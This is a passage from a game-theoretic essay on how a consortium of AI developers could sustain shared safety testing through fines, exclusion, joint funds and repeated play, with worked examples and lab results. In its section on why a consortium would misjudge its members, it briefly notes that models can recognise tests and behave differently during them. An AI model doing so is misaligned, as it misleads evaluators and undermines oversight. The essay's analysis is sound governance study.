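Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*. They let r vary in any way with the number of contributors and found that which strategy is more common in the long run depends only on the value of r when the whole group contributes. By that standard, the three consortia in the table are equivalent. In simulations of 100 players in groups of five, cooperation became the more common strategy once r at full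 contribution passed about 5.2, whether r rose steadily, followed a curve or jumped when all five contributed.

Only the return from a pool to which everyone contributes favours contributors over defectors. Over a long enough history, both strategies share equally often in pools with any given number of contributors short of the full group, so those returns help both alike. A defector can never share in a full pool, because it has not contributed. When Wang and colleagues added punishers, the returns that mattered were those in groups made up entirely of contributors or entirely of punishers.

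The cancellation depends on a population passing through every mixture of strategies many times, and on players copying higher earners only slightly more often than chance. But six companies that found a consortium do so only once. If five have joined and the sixth is hesitating, the value of the sixth contribution matters a great deal, and there may be no later rounds in which it averages out.

Members also don't benefit equally. A firm that would bear 40% of the industry's losses from an accident gets 40 cents of every dollar of benefit from preventing one. At an r of 3, it earns $1.20 for each dollar it spends, so it would pay for testing even if no other firm did. A firm with a 5% share earns only 15 cents, so it is more tempted to free-ride on accident prevention. The small firm may gain more from shared computing power, though, which Felstead lists among the benefits because a lack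 of resources can push safety work aside. The member that writes a test may also gain more from it than the others do. If a $1 million test is worth $900,000 to its maker and $300,000 to each of the other five members, r is 2.4 and an equal share would be $400,000. But the maker is only $100,000 short of covering its cost, so the sanction needed to get the test shared is much smaller than one calculated from r alone.

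### How rivalry lowers the return

All of this assumes that a member doesn't care how much the others gain. But AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so some of a rival's gains may harm the contributor.

Suppose, again with hypothetical numbers, that $1 million of testing brings each of six members $0.3 million, so that r is 1.8. The contributor gets back 30 cents on the dollar. Now suppose that every dollar a rival gains costs the contributor ten cents. The five rivals gain $1.5 million between them, which costs the contributor $150,000, and its net return falls from 0.30 to 0.15. If c is what the contributor loses for each dollar that a rival gains, the net return on one unit is

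(r/N)[1 − c(N − 1)]

With six members and c at 0.1, the bracket is one half, so every threshold for contributing doubles. Without sanctions, r must exceed 12 instead of 6. With a fine of 0.8 and everyone else punishing, the threshold rises from 1.2 to 2.4, so an r of 1.8 would be enough without rivalry but is too low with it. At c = 0.2 the bracket is zero, and the contributor gains nothing from its own testing, however large r is.

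The work on varying returns has a version of the same effect. For groups of six in a population of only eleven players, the formula of Wang and colleagues also gives a threshold of 12. Players in their model copy whoever earns more, so in a small population, a contributor that benefits the rest of its group also helps a large share of its competitors. This hardly matters with hundreds of players, but there are fewer leading AI developers than that.

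Nobody knows what c is for AI companies, and it probably differs between kinds of benefit. When a shared test saves a rival money, the rival can spend that money on competing. When testing prevents an accident that would have turned the public against AI, the rival's gain takes nothing from the contributor. But if the accident would have hurt only the rival, preventing it might deprive the contributor of customers who would have switched. So two consortia with the same r could face quite different thresholds if one mostly saves its members money and the other mostly prevents industry-wide accidents.

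Relations between the two companies in 2025 suggest c is not negligible. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month that they published their joint results, because OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. A rival allowed to test a model can also train on its answers. Musk thinks audits of the testers' logs would catch this.

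Testing by a rival can also expose a company to legal liability, because it leaves a record. Musk said that if a company releases a model after a competitor has warned it of a danger, "the liability in that case would be enormous". That may be a good reason for the public to want such tests, but it makes a company's lawyers less willing to agree to them.

Shared ownership, by contrast, increases the benefit a company gets from the testing it shares. Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to Ehsan, and also has a stake in Anthropic, so it recovers part of what those two gain from its testing. Independent evaluators, which the 2023 proposal would have admitted as members, have no competing models to protect.

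Gleave proposed addressing the problem of the least safe model by developing safety techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages. Developers would then adopt them without the threat of sanctions. But a company that invented such a technique would have a good reason not to share it.

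## Who pays for the sanctions, and what if a developer stays outside?

A member that contributes but leaves the punishing to others gets the same benefits as a punisher at a lower cost. Theorists call it a second-order free rider. It has kept its promise about testing, so the other members may not resent it much. But fines require members who are willing to impose them, and a group can end up with too few.

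Suppose again that there are six members, and that $1 million of testing brings each of them $300,000, so that r is 1.8. With a fine of 0.8, each punisher takes $160,000 from a defector and spends $40,000 doing it. If all six contribute and punish, a member that defects saves $700,000 and loses $800,000, so nobody defects. Now suppose that one member stops punishing. It still faces five punishers, so it keeps contributing. But each of the other five now faces only four, who would take $640,000 from it, so it would gain $60,000 by defecting. A single second-order free rider is therefore enough to undo the arrangement, and the members might not find out until somebody defected, because there would be nobody to punish before then.

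In a large population, the share of punishers falls gradually. Sasaki and Uchida show that it drops a little whenever a few defectors appear, because punishers give up some of their payoff to remove them and the other contributors don't. With the payoffs above, defection becomes profitable once the share of punishers falls below 87.5%.

A group might slow this down if pooled testing were worth more when everyone helped enforce the rules, perhaps because members would then trust one another's reports. In Wang and colleagues' model, a higher return in groups made up entirely of punishers makes punishers more common. Most proposed remedies instead address the cost of punishing or change the punishment.

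### Taking turns

*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) describes a model in which contributors take turns at random to punish defectors. In each round, every contributor has the same chance p of becoming a punisher. If at least one does, every defector pays the full fine, and the punishers split a cost equal to the total fines. A lone punisher facing five defectors therefore pays five times what each of them loses.

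Once everybody contributes, nobody gains by defecting if

p > 1 − [1 − (1 − r/N)/β]^(1/(N − 1))

With six members, r at 1.8 and a fine of $1 million, p must exceed about 21%. At that level, the chance that at least one of the other five is on duty is 70%, so a defector's expected fine equals the $700,000 it saves. With a fine of $800,000, p must exceed 34%.

Cooperation is harder to start. Chen and colleagues find that more than half the population must contribute at the outset, however heavy the fine, because punishers pay as much in total as defectors lose. Suppose there are six firms, the fine is $1 million, and each contributor is on duty half the time. A firm does slightly better by joining if four of the other five have joined, but it does better by staying out if only three have.

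The model also assumes that a contributor who draws the job of punishing does it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they set second-order free riding aside. They solve the problem of punishment that takes as much from the punisher as from the punished. A developer whose turn it was to investigate a partner could still do the work slowly or badly, but a duty that falls on a named firm at a set time is easier to check than a general willingness to punish. A rota may also work as well as a lottery. In simulations where players interacted only with neighbours, contributors beat defectors if they swapped the job after every round, and lost if half of them held it permanently, because the permanent punishers became separated from the other contributors and left them unprotected.

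### A jointly funded body

Members could instead pay into a fund before anyone knows whether there will be a defector. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares such a fund with peer punishment. The fund's main advantage is that everyone can see who has paid, even in a year when all members do their testing. The body can therefore fine second-order free riders, who do their testing but don't pay into the fund, as well as defectors.

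These extra fines are essential. In a limiting case that Sigmund and colleagues solve exactly, a population without them spends only a seventh of its time with everyone paying into the fund, while a population with them stays in that state. The drawback is that members pay for the fund even when there is nobody to punish, which the paper sums up as "Efficiency is traded for stability". The result also requires that players can decline to take part, since free riders took over when participation was compulsory.

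The fine for not funding the body has to exceed the fee. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, shows how sharp this threshold can be, again with players who interact only with neighbours. The fee was 1, and contributors who didn't pay it owed half of a defector's fine. These contributors displaced the players who funded the body when a defector's fine was 1.99, but the funders displaced them when it was 2.01. Under some conditions the fund could cover its costs with half the population defecting, but not if even a small share of contributors refused to pay.

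A small group can split the cost of the sanctioning body if its upkeep is fixed. In *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024) let the funders share the bill once there are enough of them to set the body up. Suppose six developers share a body costing $600,000 a year. Each pays $100,000, so the fine for not paying must be higher than that. A member that neither funds the body nor does its testing saves $800,000, so its fine must exceed that amount. If everyone complies, each member still nets $700,000 a year. But a body that investigates six firms may cost nearly as much as one that investigates sixty. Ishikawa and Fontanari think such institutions make sense only for very large groups, and that peer punishment or small coalitions suit small groups better.

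People seem willing to pay for a sanctions fund if refusing is expensive. In Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, volunteers in groups of five could contribute €0.50 to a pool that the experimenters multiplied by 3.1. After the first ten of 25 rounds, contributors who didn't punish faced the same fines as defectors. In groups that could choose between a fund and peer punishment, most members chose the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared. In groups that had only the fund, the new fines reduced average earnings by about a third.

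That loss was so large partly because the fee was €0.50, the same as the contribution. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately chose an inefficient fund to see whether people would prefer stability to higher earnings. They also made the rule that non-funders would be fined, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a group would have adopted it on its own. The founders of an AI consortium would have to agree to such a rule.

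### Shutting a defector out

A consortium that can stop sharing with a defector doesn't need to fine it. In the example of the six developers, a firm that defects saves $1 million but forgoes $300,000 from its own testing, a net saving of $700,000. It still receives $300,000 from each of the other five, or $1.5 million in total. If they withhold half of that, the firm loses $750,000, which is more than it saves by defecting.

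In general, if j other members contribute and they withhold a share e of the benefits from a defector, contributing pays when

r > N/(1 + ej)

If five contributors can withhold half the benefits, the threshold is about 1.7. If they can withhold all of them, it falls to 1, the point at which pooling becomes worthwhile. The table shows how much they would have to withhold when r is 1.8.

| Other members who contribute | What a defector receives from them | Share they must withhold |
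|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.5 million | 47% |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 58% |
| 3 | $0.9 million | 78% |
| 2 | $0.6 million | Withholding everything is not enough |

Exclusion works best in a consortium that is already running, since a group with few contributors has little to withhold. But Sasaki and Uchida find that members who exclude defectors can spread even through a population of defectors. In their model, the remaining members divide an excluded player's share. A lone excluder that shuts out five defectors therefore keeps the whole return on its own contribution. When r is 1.8, its net gain is 0.8 of a contribution before the cost of excluding, so it comes out ahead if exclusion always succeeds and costs less than 0.16 of a contribution per defector. When the other five members are all excluders, each needs only a 12% chance of success to deter a defector.

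This reward also counters second-order free riding. As long as a few defectors keep appearing, groups with an excluder earn more, and excluders don't die out the way punishers do.

Shared computing time works like this, because a member can use the hours another member loses, but test results don't, because a report is no more useful to five readers than to six. Members might still gain from excluding a competitor. If each dollar a rival gains costs each other member ten cents, withholding $750,000 from it is worth $75,000 to each of them. But they would gain just as much by excluding a rival that had done nothing wrong.

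A consortium also cannot withhold every benefit. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could presumably stop sending information to a firm that broke their sharing agreement. But if testing prevents an accident that would have brought new regulation for the whole industry, the excluded firm benefits too. If the others can withhold only $100,000 of the $300,000, complete exclusion would cost a defector $500,000, which is less than the firm saves by defecting.

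Delay also weakens the sanction. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) finds that the timing of exclusion is crucial, because defectors keep what they gained in earlier rounds. If the six developers' benefits arrive evenly over a year, excluding a defector after six months costs it $750,000, but excluding it after seven months costs it $625,000, which is too little to deter defection. Sasaki and Uchida also assume that detecting defection costs almost nothing. If excluders have to pay for constant monitoring, contributors who don't monitor do better, and the second-order problem returns.

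Exclusion may do the most harm to people outside the consortium, because the excluded developer can still release its next model, but without the others' tests. Members could be harmed too. If losing the tests raised the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and the accident would cost each of the other five members $50 million, each would expect to lose $500,000 by excluding the firm. They might well decide not to carry out the threat, and the firm might foresee this. A consortium could instead keep sending a defector urgent safety warnings while withholding staff, computing time and routine results. That would be safer, but it would deter defection only if what is withheld makes up enough of the benefit of membership, and if competition law lets members withhold it from a rival.

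### A developer that never joins

Members can penalize a firm that never agreed to these sanctions only by withholding their results from it. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, study a sanctioning body that binds only those who join, while outsiders receive the full benefit. By their reasoning, four of the six developers in the example would set one up. Leaving aside the cost of the body, each member would net $200,000 and each of the two outsiders $1.2 million. None of the four would want to drop out, because the remaining three wouldn't go ahead, since they would lose $100,000 each.

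In their experiment, people mostly refused such bargains. They played in groups of four, and about three quarters of the bodies they set up included everyone. When all four were willing to join, they went ahead 69% of the time in one version of the game and 91% in the other. When one or two held out, those rates fell below 23% and 38%. Many groups gave up a body that would have left its members better off, apparently because someone else would have benefited without joining. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that larger groups, of eight or twelve, almost never formed an institution. A consortium of six falls between the group sizes in these experiments.

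Outsiders may also do more than free-ride. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) models outsiders who add to the members' pool or take from it. Players in groups of five can contribute, defect, contribute and punish, or stay out for a fixed payoff of 1, the size of one contribution. Each punisher gives up 0.3 to take 1 from each defector. Four punishers would take 4 from a defector, five times the fine of 0.8 used earlier. Punishment "dominates" if, in the long run, the population spends more than half its time with everyone punishing.

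| Effect of each outsider on the pool | Synergy factor at which punishment dominates | Time spent with everyone punishing at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | About 1.4 | 88% |
| None | 2 | 86% |
| Takes 1 | Above 3 | 13% |

The threshold is 2 because each player in a group where everyone contributes nets r − 1, which equals the payoff for staying out when r is 2. It marks where players start to gain by joining, whereas the threshold for sanctions marks where those who have joined start to gain by contributing. Averaged over the possible mixtures of punishers and outsiders, an outsider's help is worth about 0.6 to a punisher, which lowers the threshold to 1.4. The same calculation gives 2.6 for harmful outsiders. Punishment needed a higher r than that to dominate because punishers rarely took over a population of outsiders. At r = 3, the population spent 85% of its time with everyone staying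 out.

Helpful outsiders can also make punishment collapse. With r still at 3, Song and colleagues lowered the payoff for staying out to 0.5. Punishment continued to dominate when outsiders had no effect or did harm, but when they helped, everyone ended up defecting. Normally, a population of defectors earns nothing, so players leave for the safe payoff outside, and contributors and punishers can then spread again. When outsiders add to the pool, defectors earn something from it and have less reason to leave, so the payoff for staying out has to exceed about 0.6 to draw them away.

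The model's rise from 2 to above 3 with harmful outsiders probably doesn't carry over to a developer whose accident would hurt the whole industry. In the model, staying out brings a safe payoff that other outsiders can't reduce, but an AI company can't escape a public backlash by leaving a consortium. Another developer's accident would hurt the company about as much inside the consortium as outside, so the risk does little to make leaving more attractive.

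The outsider could still weaken the consortium by lowering r. In the earlier accident example, $1 million of testing lowered the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, which gave an r of 3. If there is a 40% chance that the outsider will cause the same disaster, the testing lowers the overall chance by only 0.6 points, and r falls to 1.8. If that chance is 2%, r falls only to 2.94.

Nobody can estimate that chance well, but the companies outside the Frontier Model Forum do worse on at least one public assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F overall, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D-. The four Forum members it graded received between a C+ and a D+. These grades describe what companies do and disclose, and they don't measure how likely an accident is.

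Some harm from outsiders, such as the copying of AI models that Bloomberg reported, makes cooperation more valuable. Song and colleagues' model doesn't include this effect, because its outsiders take a fixed amount from the pool whatever the members do.

If an outsider publishes good tests, anyone can use them, so they don't make membership more attractive the way help does in the model. They may also lower r, because a consortium gains less from writing a virology test if a good one is already free. Help that goes only to members, such as a grant to the consortium, is closer to what Song and colleagues studied. It could bring in developers that would otherwise stay out, but it could also keep a consortium going after its members had stopped contributing.

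## Do errors and real players weaken the result?

The thresholds worked out so far hold only if members do what they intend and the others see accurately what they did. In a real consortium, a member might miss a contribution it meant to make, and the others might fine the wrong firm. Even with perfect records, the people running these firms might not punish when the model predicts they will, or might punish a firm that had done nothing wrong.

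### Slips, misjudgements and mutations

An implementation error occurs when a firm fails to act as it intended. For example, an emergency might keep its testers at home, though it still plans to send them next time. A detection error occurs when other members miss a defection or mistake a contributor for a defector. Evolutionary models usually also include mutation, which changes a player's strategy at random. The closest equivalent in a consortium is probably a new chief executive who drops the company's policy on shared testing for reasons unrelated to what it costs or earns.

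Hintze and Adami simulated mutation rates of 0.1%, 1% and 2%, which could be mistaken for error rates. A mutation replaced a copied player's probability of contributing, or of punishing, with a random number between 0 and 1. The higher the mutation rate, the higher the synergy factor had to be before players contributed half the time.

In their 2012 paper, Hintze and Adami described the mutation rate's influence as weak, and found that mutation made the switch to cooperation more gradual. Mutation draws a random number between 0 and 1, which averages one half, so it keeps adding contributors to a population of defectors and defectors to a population of contributors. In the 2010 runs without punishment, cooperation appeared below the predicted threshold of 5, and the switch moved up towards 5 as mutation became rarer. So mutation doesn't always raise the threshold, and we can't use these simulations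 to predict what happens when a firm misses a deadline.

Some models include slips directly, and several of these study indirect reciprocity, in which players meet in pairs and decide whether to help a partner based on the partner's reputation. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), a player who means to help sometimes fails. If players merely refuse to help partners in bad standing, cooperation can be stable only when the benefit of help, multiplied by the chance that it goes through, exceeds its cost. If they punish those partners instead, the harm done by the punishment is added to that expected benefit. Suppose that help costs 1 and is worth 1.2. Without punishment, cooperation survives only if fewer than one in six attempts fail. With a punishment that does 0.5 of harm and costs less than 1 to impose, it can survive even if more than half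 fail.

Slips lower payoffs even when cooperation survives. If 10% of attempts fail in that model, about 9% of players are in bad standing at any time and receive no help, and average payoffs fall by 18%, before counting the cost of any punishment. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) treats slips and misperceptions separately. Under a strict norm that also condemns players for helping someone in bad standing, the ratio of benefit to cost needed for cooperation rises without limit as either error becomes more common.

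Players can also misread what others earn and so copy the wrong strategy. *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (2026) calculates the smallest incentive that still produces cooperation when this happens. It does not cover slips, which it treats as a different problem.

### How far errors move the threshold

None of these models uses the six-member consortium's payoffs, but errors are easy to add to those payoffs. The results are only illustrative because nobody knows the error rates.

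Suppose that the other five members all contribute and punish, but they miss a share m of defections and wrongly fine a share f of contributors. A sixth member that does neither loses β(1 − m) in fines on average. If it contributes and punishes, it pays its unit and gets r/N of it back. It also loses βf to wrongful fines, and spends γf on punishing contributors that it mistakes for defectors. Contributing pays when

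r > N(1 − β(1 − m − f) + γf)

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, the threshold for a group of six rises from 1.2 without errors to 2.28 when both error rates are 10%, and to 3.9 when they are 25%.

Slips do much less. Suppose that detection is perfect, but every member that means to contribute fails to do so with probability e. The contribution it misses costs it nothing, and although it pays a fine for each slip, a deliberate defector pays that fine every time. The only new burden is the cost of punishing others for their slips, and the condition becomes

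r > N(1 − β + γe/(1 − e))

The table gives the threshold for each kind of error on its own, and for the two detection errors together.

| Error rate | Members miss contributions they meant to make | Members overlook defections | Members wrongly fine contributors | Both detection errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1.26 | 1.44 | 1.5 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 1.33 | 1.68 | 1.8 | 2.28 |
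| 25% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

In the earlier example, where $1 million of testing brings each member $300,000, the consortium has an r of 1.8 and could tolerate each type of detection error at a rate of about 5.5%. With an r of 3, it could tolerate a rate of almost 17%.

Mistakes hardly affect the threshold, but they reduce what members earn. At an r of 1.8, each member nets $800,000 a year if nobody makes mistakes. This falls to $620,000 if members miss 10% of their contributions, because there is less testing to share and members spend money on fining one another. If they contribute every time but wrongly fine each other 10% of the time, it falls only to $700,000. So a consortium could be stable even though its members earn less than they hoped, or could earn them a fair amount until one member noticed that it could earn more by defecting.

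Heavier fines can make up for poor detection as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. With an r of 1.8 and each error rate at 10%, raising the fine from $800,000 to just over $900,000 would be enough. If each rate were 25%, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 million, and an honest member would lose about $425,000 of its $800,000 a year to mistaken punishment. The members might then reasonably prefer to have no sanctions and no consortium.

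*Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) likewise finds that cooperation becomes harder when defectors often pass for contributors, but that punishment helps to sustain it. Earlier studies of indirect reciprocity examined mistakes in telling good reputations from bad ones, and found weaker support for punishment. The kind of mistake members make can therefore matter as much as the number.

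Occasional mistakes can even help sustain cooperation. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) studies groups whose members stop contributing once too many others have failed to. If nobody ever defects, strict members, who tolerate few failures, earn the same as lenient members, who tolerate more. Lenient members can then gradually become more common until nobody would react to a defector. Mistakes prevent this because strict and lenient members respond to them differently, so they no longer earn the same.

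The drawback is that cooperation ends sooner. Take six players of the strictest type, who all stop after a single failure, and suppose that each round has a 95% chance of leading to another. Without slips, they cooperate for 20 rounds on average. With a 1% chance of a slip per player per round, they cooperate for about nine, and with a 10% chance for only two. (Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, look for strategies that can recover from such slips.)

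Honest mistakes by one member might help a consortium in a similar way, because the other members would see who still enforces the rules.

### Why a consortium would misjudge its members

Detection errors matter most, and shared safety testing seems likely to produce many. Members can count the computing hours a firm supplies, but they can't easily tell how hard its testers tried. A red team that reports no flaws may have examined a safe model thoroughly or a dangerous one carelessly.

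Suppose a diligent team finds a flaw in half of its tests and a careless team finds one in a quarter. If the consortium fined every team whose test found no flaw, it would wrongly fine half of the diligent teams and miss a quarter of the careless ones. With the usual values for fines and costs, the threshold would be 5.4, hardly better than the 6 that applies without sanctions. The consortium could do better by waiting to judge several tests together.

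| Tests judged together | A team pays the fine if it finds flaws in | Diligent teams wrongly fined | Careless teams missed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50% | 25% | 5.4 |
| 4 | No more than 1 | 31% | 26% | 4.3 |
| 16 | No more than 5 | 11% | 19% | 2.7 |

Sixteen tests might take years, though, and the calculation assumes that the test results are independent. If the models share a weakness that the team's methods cannot find, a diligent team could repeatedly find nothing.

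Models can make this worse by recognising some tests and behaving differently in them. A diligent team would then find fewer flaws and look more like a careless one. Training models against familiar tests, which Musk worried about, would have the same effect. A perfect score, such as Mythos's on CyBench, also doesn't show whether the testers made an effort to bring out the model's abilities.

Consortium members would also often judge one another from the same reports. If a report is misleading, all five of the other members are likely to make the same mistake. Shared mistakes don't change the average fines in the formula, but they do mean that a second opinion from within the group may not help much.

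### What people do when the record is unreliable

Fehr and Gächter started the modern series of punishment experiments in 2000 by letting people in a public goods game pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions rose. In most of the experiments that followed, everyone could see exactly what the others had contributed.

Ambrus and Greiner, in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested the effect of errors in the public record of contributions. They put 339 students in groups of three that stayed together for 50 rounds. In each round, a player could either keep 20 points or contribute them all. Contributing gave each of the three players 10 points, so r was 1.5. In half of the versions, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing on the record as no contribution, and players knew this. A defector never appeared as a contributor.

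Some groups could not punish. In others, each player could spend up to 5 points on punishing each partner. Under regular punishment, each point spent took 3 from the target, who could not lose more than that round's earnings from the game. Under strong punishment, each point spent took 6, without that limit. When nobody punished, each player earned 20 points a round if nobody contributed and 30 if everyone did.

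| Punishment available | Contributions, accurate record | Earnings per round, accurate record | Contributions, unreliable record | Earnings per round, unreliable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 22.80 | 20% | 22.02 |
| Regular | 62% | 23.66 | 48% | 19.10 |
| Strong | 88% | 25.45 | 80% | 23.48 |

With an unreliable record, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left players with less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. The evidence that they also earned less than players in groups without punishment is mixed. Ambrus and Greiner found a significant loss in a regression, but not in a simpler comparison of group averages (p = 0.319). Players clearly earned more with strong punishment than with regular punishment, and about as much as with none.

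The published averages also allow a rough check of the threshold. A player who defected saved 10 points. Under regular punishment with an unreliable record, a player recorded as a defector lost about 6.7 points, while a contributor lost about 1.8 on average, including the times when the record was wrong. The difference, about 5 points, was only half of what defection saved, yet players contributed 48% of the time. Under strong punishment, the difference was between 7 and 8 points, and they contributed 80% of the time. So players contributed much more than the one-round formula would predict from the punishment they received. This was probably partly because they were going to meet again. It may also be that most of the defections in these averages came from groups that seldom punished, while in stricter groups the threat of punishment was enough to keep players contributing.

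Defectors who lost points to punishment were more likely to contribute in the next round, but contributors who lost points were less likely to. The drop was smaller among contributors whose contributions had been recorded wrongly, perhaps because they could see why they had been punished, but it was still present. An AI company that sent good testers and was fined anyway might also send fewer the next year, and the formula doesn't account for this.

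### Does it help to require agreement?

A consortium might try to avoid wrongful fines by requiring several members to agree on each one. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) tested this with 252 participants in groups of six, with an r of 2.4. The groups changed after every round. In half of the sessions, each player had a 20% chance of seeing any other player's contribution as a defection, or a defection as a contribution. A punisher gave up 2 points to take 6 from another player.

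A player saved 12 points by defecting. With accurate information, two punishers were enough to cancel that saving, and three made contributing the better choice. With 20% errors, contributing was the better choice only if at least four of the other five players punished, because three would take only 10.8 points more from a defector than from a contributor. Cooperation was therefore still possible in principle, but only if no more than one of those five didn't punish.

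When players decided individually whether to punish, punishment raised the chance of contributing by 30 percentage points despite the errors, although the effect weakened over time. Average earnings were still 1.7 points lower than in rounds without punishment. Requiring two or three players to agree worked very well when information was accurate, raising earnings by about 13 and 17 points. With errors, contributions under both rules were about the same as without punishment, and earnings fell.

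The stricter rule should have done well in theory, but many players weren't willing to punish. If all five of the others had been willing, requiring three votes would have made a defector lose 22.3 points more than a contributor, compared with 18 when each player acted alone. Under both voting rules, players were about 70 percentage points less likely to punish an apparent defector when they knew they might be mistaken. When too few players voted to punish, defectors went unpunished as well as contributors.

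The matter is not settled, because van Miltenburg and colleagues mention a later working paper by Ambrus and Greiner in which collective decisions did better than individual ones, with and without errors. In the 2017 experiment, a second vote added information because each player's mistakes were independent, but it would add very little among AI developers who all relied on the same misleading report.

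Agreement can also lower the cost of punishment. In a model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, players signal that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others signal too. The total cost of punishing a defector falls as more of them take part. In groups of 18, punishers could persist with a synergy factor of only 2, even though 10% of those who would normally have contributed defected by mistake or because contributing was unusually costly for them. However, punishers had to be fairly common to begin with. When the total cost didn't fall as more players punished, punishment became stable only if punishers were much more common.

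Real groups can manage this kind of coordination, at least when punishing costs little. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten students play for ten rounds and then leave written advice for the next group. A player who contributed nothing saved 40 cents, and each punisher took away 10 cents, so it took four punishers to remove the gain, the same number the threshold formula gives. When punishing cost one cent a round, it died out by the fourth generation of one series but then recovered, and an average of five players punished in the last seven generations. Across both experiments, whether punishing persisted depended strongly on its cost. Players who noticed when few others were punishing and stopped contributing earned slightly more than the rest.

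### Punishing contributors, and retaliation

Some people punish contributors on purpose. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, this happened even when the record was accurate, and even in the first round, when there was no earlier offence to avenge. It was uncommon there and very rare in van Miltenburg and colleagues' experiment. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, also find that people punish contributors much less often than defectors. Participants punished contributors more when most of their partners were cooperating.

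Hintze and Adami did not model such behaviour but doubted that it would change their overall findings. In some simulations they rewarded defectors, and players still switched to cooperation once the synergy factor was high enough. This suggests that a threshold would still exist, though it might move.

In the six-member consortium, retaliation could raise the threshold considerably. Suppose that four of the other members contribute and punish, and the fifth defects. As calculated earlier, the sixth firm gains by contributing and punishing once r exceeds 2.4. If the defector retaliates by taking $160,000 from every firm that punishes it, that threshold rises to 3.36. The sixth firm could avoid the retaliation by contributing without punishing, which becomes profitable at an r of about 2.2. With an r of 3, it would therefore keep testing but leave enforcement to the others, so retaliation would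 have created another second-order free rider.

This danger may be greater outside the laboratory. Van Miltenburg and colleagues' participants could not find out who had punished them, and Ambrus and Greiner shuffled the order in which players appeared on the screen. In a consortium of six, the accused firm would probably know who had complained and could retaliate outside the testing program, for example by hiring the accuser's staff.

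### Did the return on contributions predict the outcome?

Most punishment experiments change only one or two features of the game at a time, which makes it hard to tell how much each feature matters. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once. Their 7,100 participants played under 360 sets of conditions, in groups of 2 to 20 and for 1 to 30 rounds. Each game with punishment was paired with an otherwise identical game without it. The researchers built a statistical model from the first 320 sets and tested its predictions on the last 40.

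Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players could give in the first stage, and from 74% to 82% in the second, but it lowered earnings on average. On a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone does and nothing is spent on punishment, first-stage earnings were 0.71 without punishment and 0.63 with it. In the second stage the fall was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and might have been due to chance (p = 0.056).

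The effect varied widely around these averages. In the first stage, it ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% loss, although those figures come from grouping similar games. In the second, where 8 to 12 groups played under each set of conditions, it ranged from a 29% improvement to a 44% loss. The statistical model explained about half of the variation in new games. Experts' predictions were hardly better than always guessing the average, and none of the 553 experts and laypeople predicted better than the model.

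Communication was by far the best predictor. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the information about which groups could chat, the model's prediction error rose by 60%. The error rose by 18% when they scrambled whether players had to opt in to contributing or opt out, and by 11.5% when they scrambled the number of rounds.

The return on contributions was not a leading predictor. Alsobay and colleagues measured it as the amount a player gets back from each unit contributed, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. This is r/N, the quantity at the centre of the threshold formula. A higher return consistently made punishment more beneficial, as the theory would suggest, but the effect was too small to improve the predictions much. The damage a punisher could do for each coin spent mattered least of all. If crossing the threshold mainly decided whether sanctions are worthwhile, these two quantities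 should have been among the most useful predictors.

This is an imperfect test of the threshold, though, because the formula predicts whether people contribute, while the statistical model predicted what they earned after paying for punishment. The model also took into account how well similar groups had done without punishment. Since groups with a high return probably contributed more even then, that figure may already have reflected some of the influence of r. A group can also cross the threshold and still lose money if its players spend more on fines than they gain from extra contributions, as happened with regular punishment in some of these games.

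The finding about communication may be more useful for an AI consortium. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could talk to each other, and less so when they could see one another's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects of its members and avoid arbitrary or retaliatory punishment. AI developers would interact over a long period, and they can talk within the limits of antitrust law.

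## What changes when members are few, named and meet repeatedly?

A consortium of three to six AI developers doesn't fit the assumptions behind the threshold formula, which are that players meet at random, anonymously and only once, benefit equally, and change strategy by imitating others. Some of these differences make cooperation easier and others make it harder. Repetition matters most, because it can keep patient members contributing without any fines at almost any synergy factor above 1.

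### The same few firms every year

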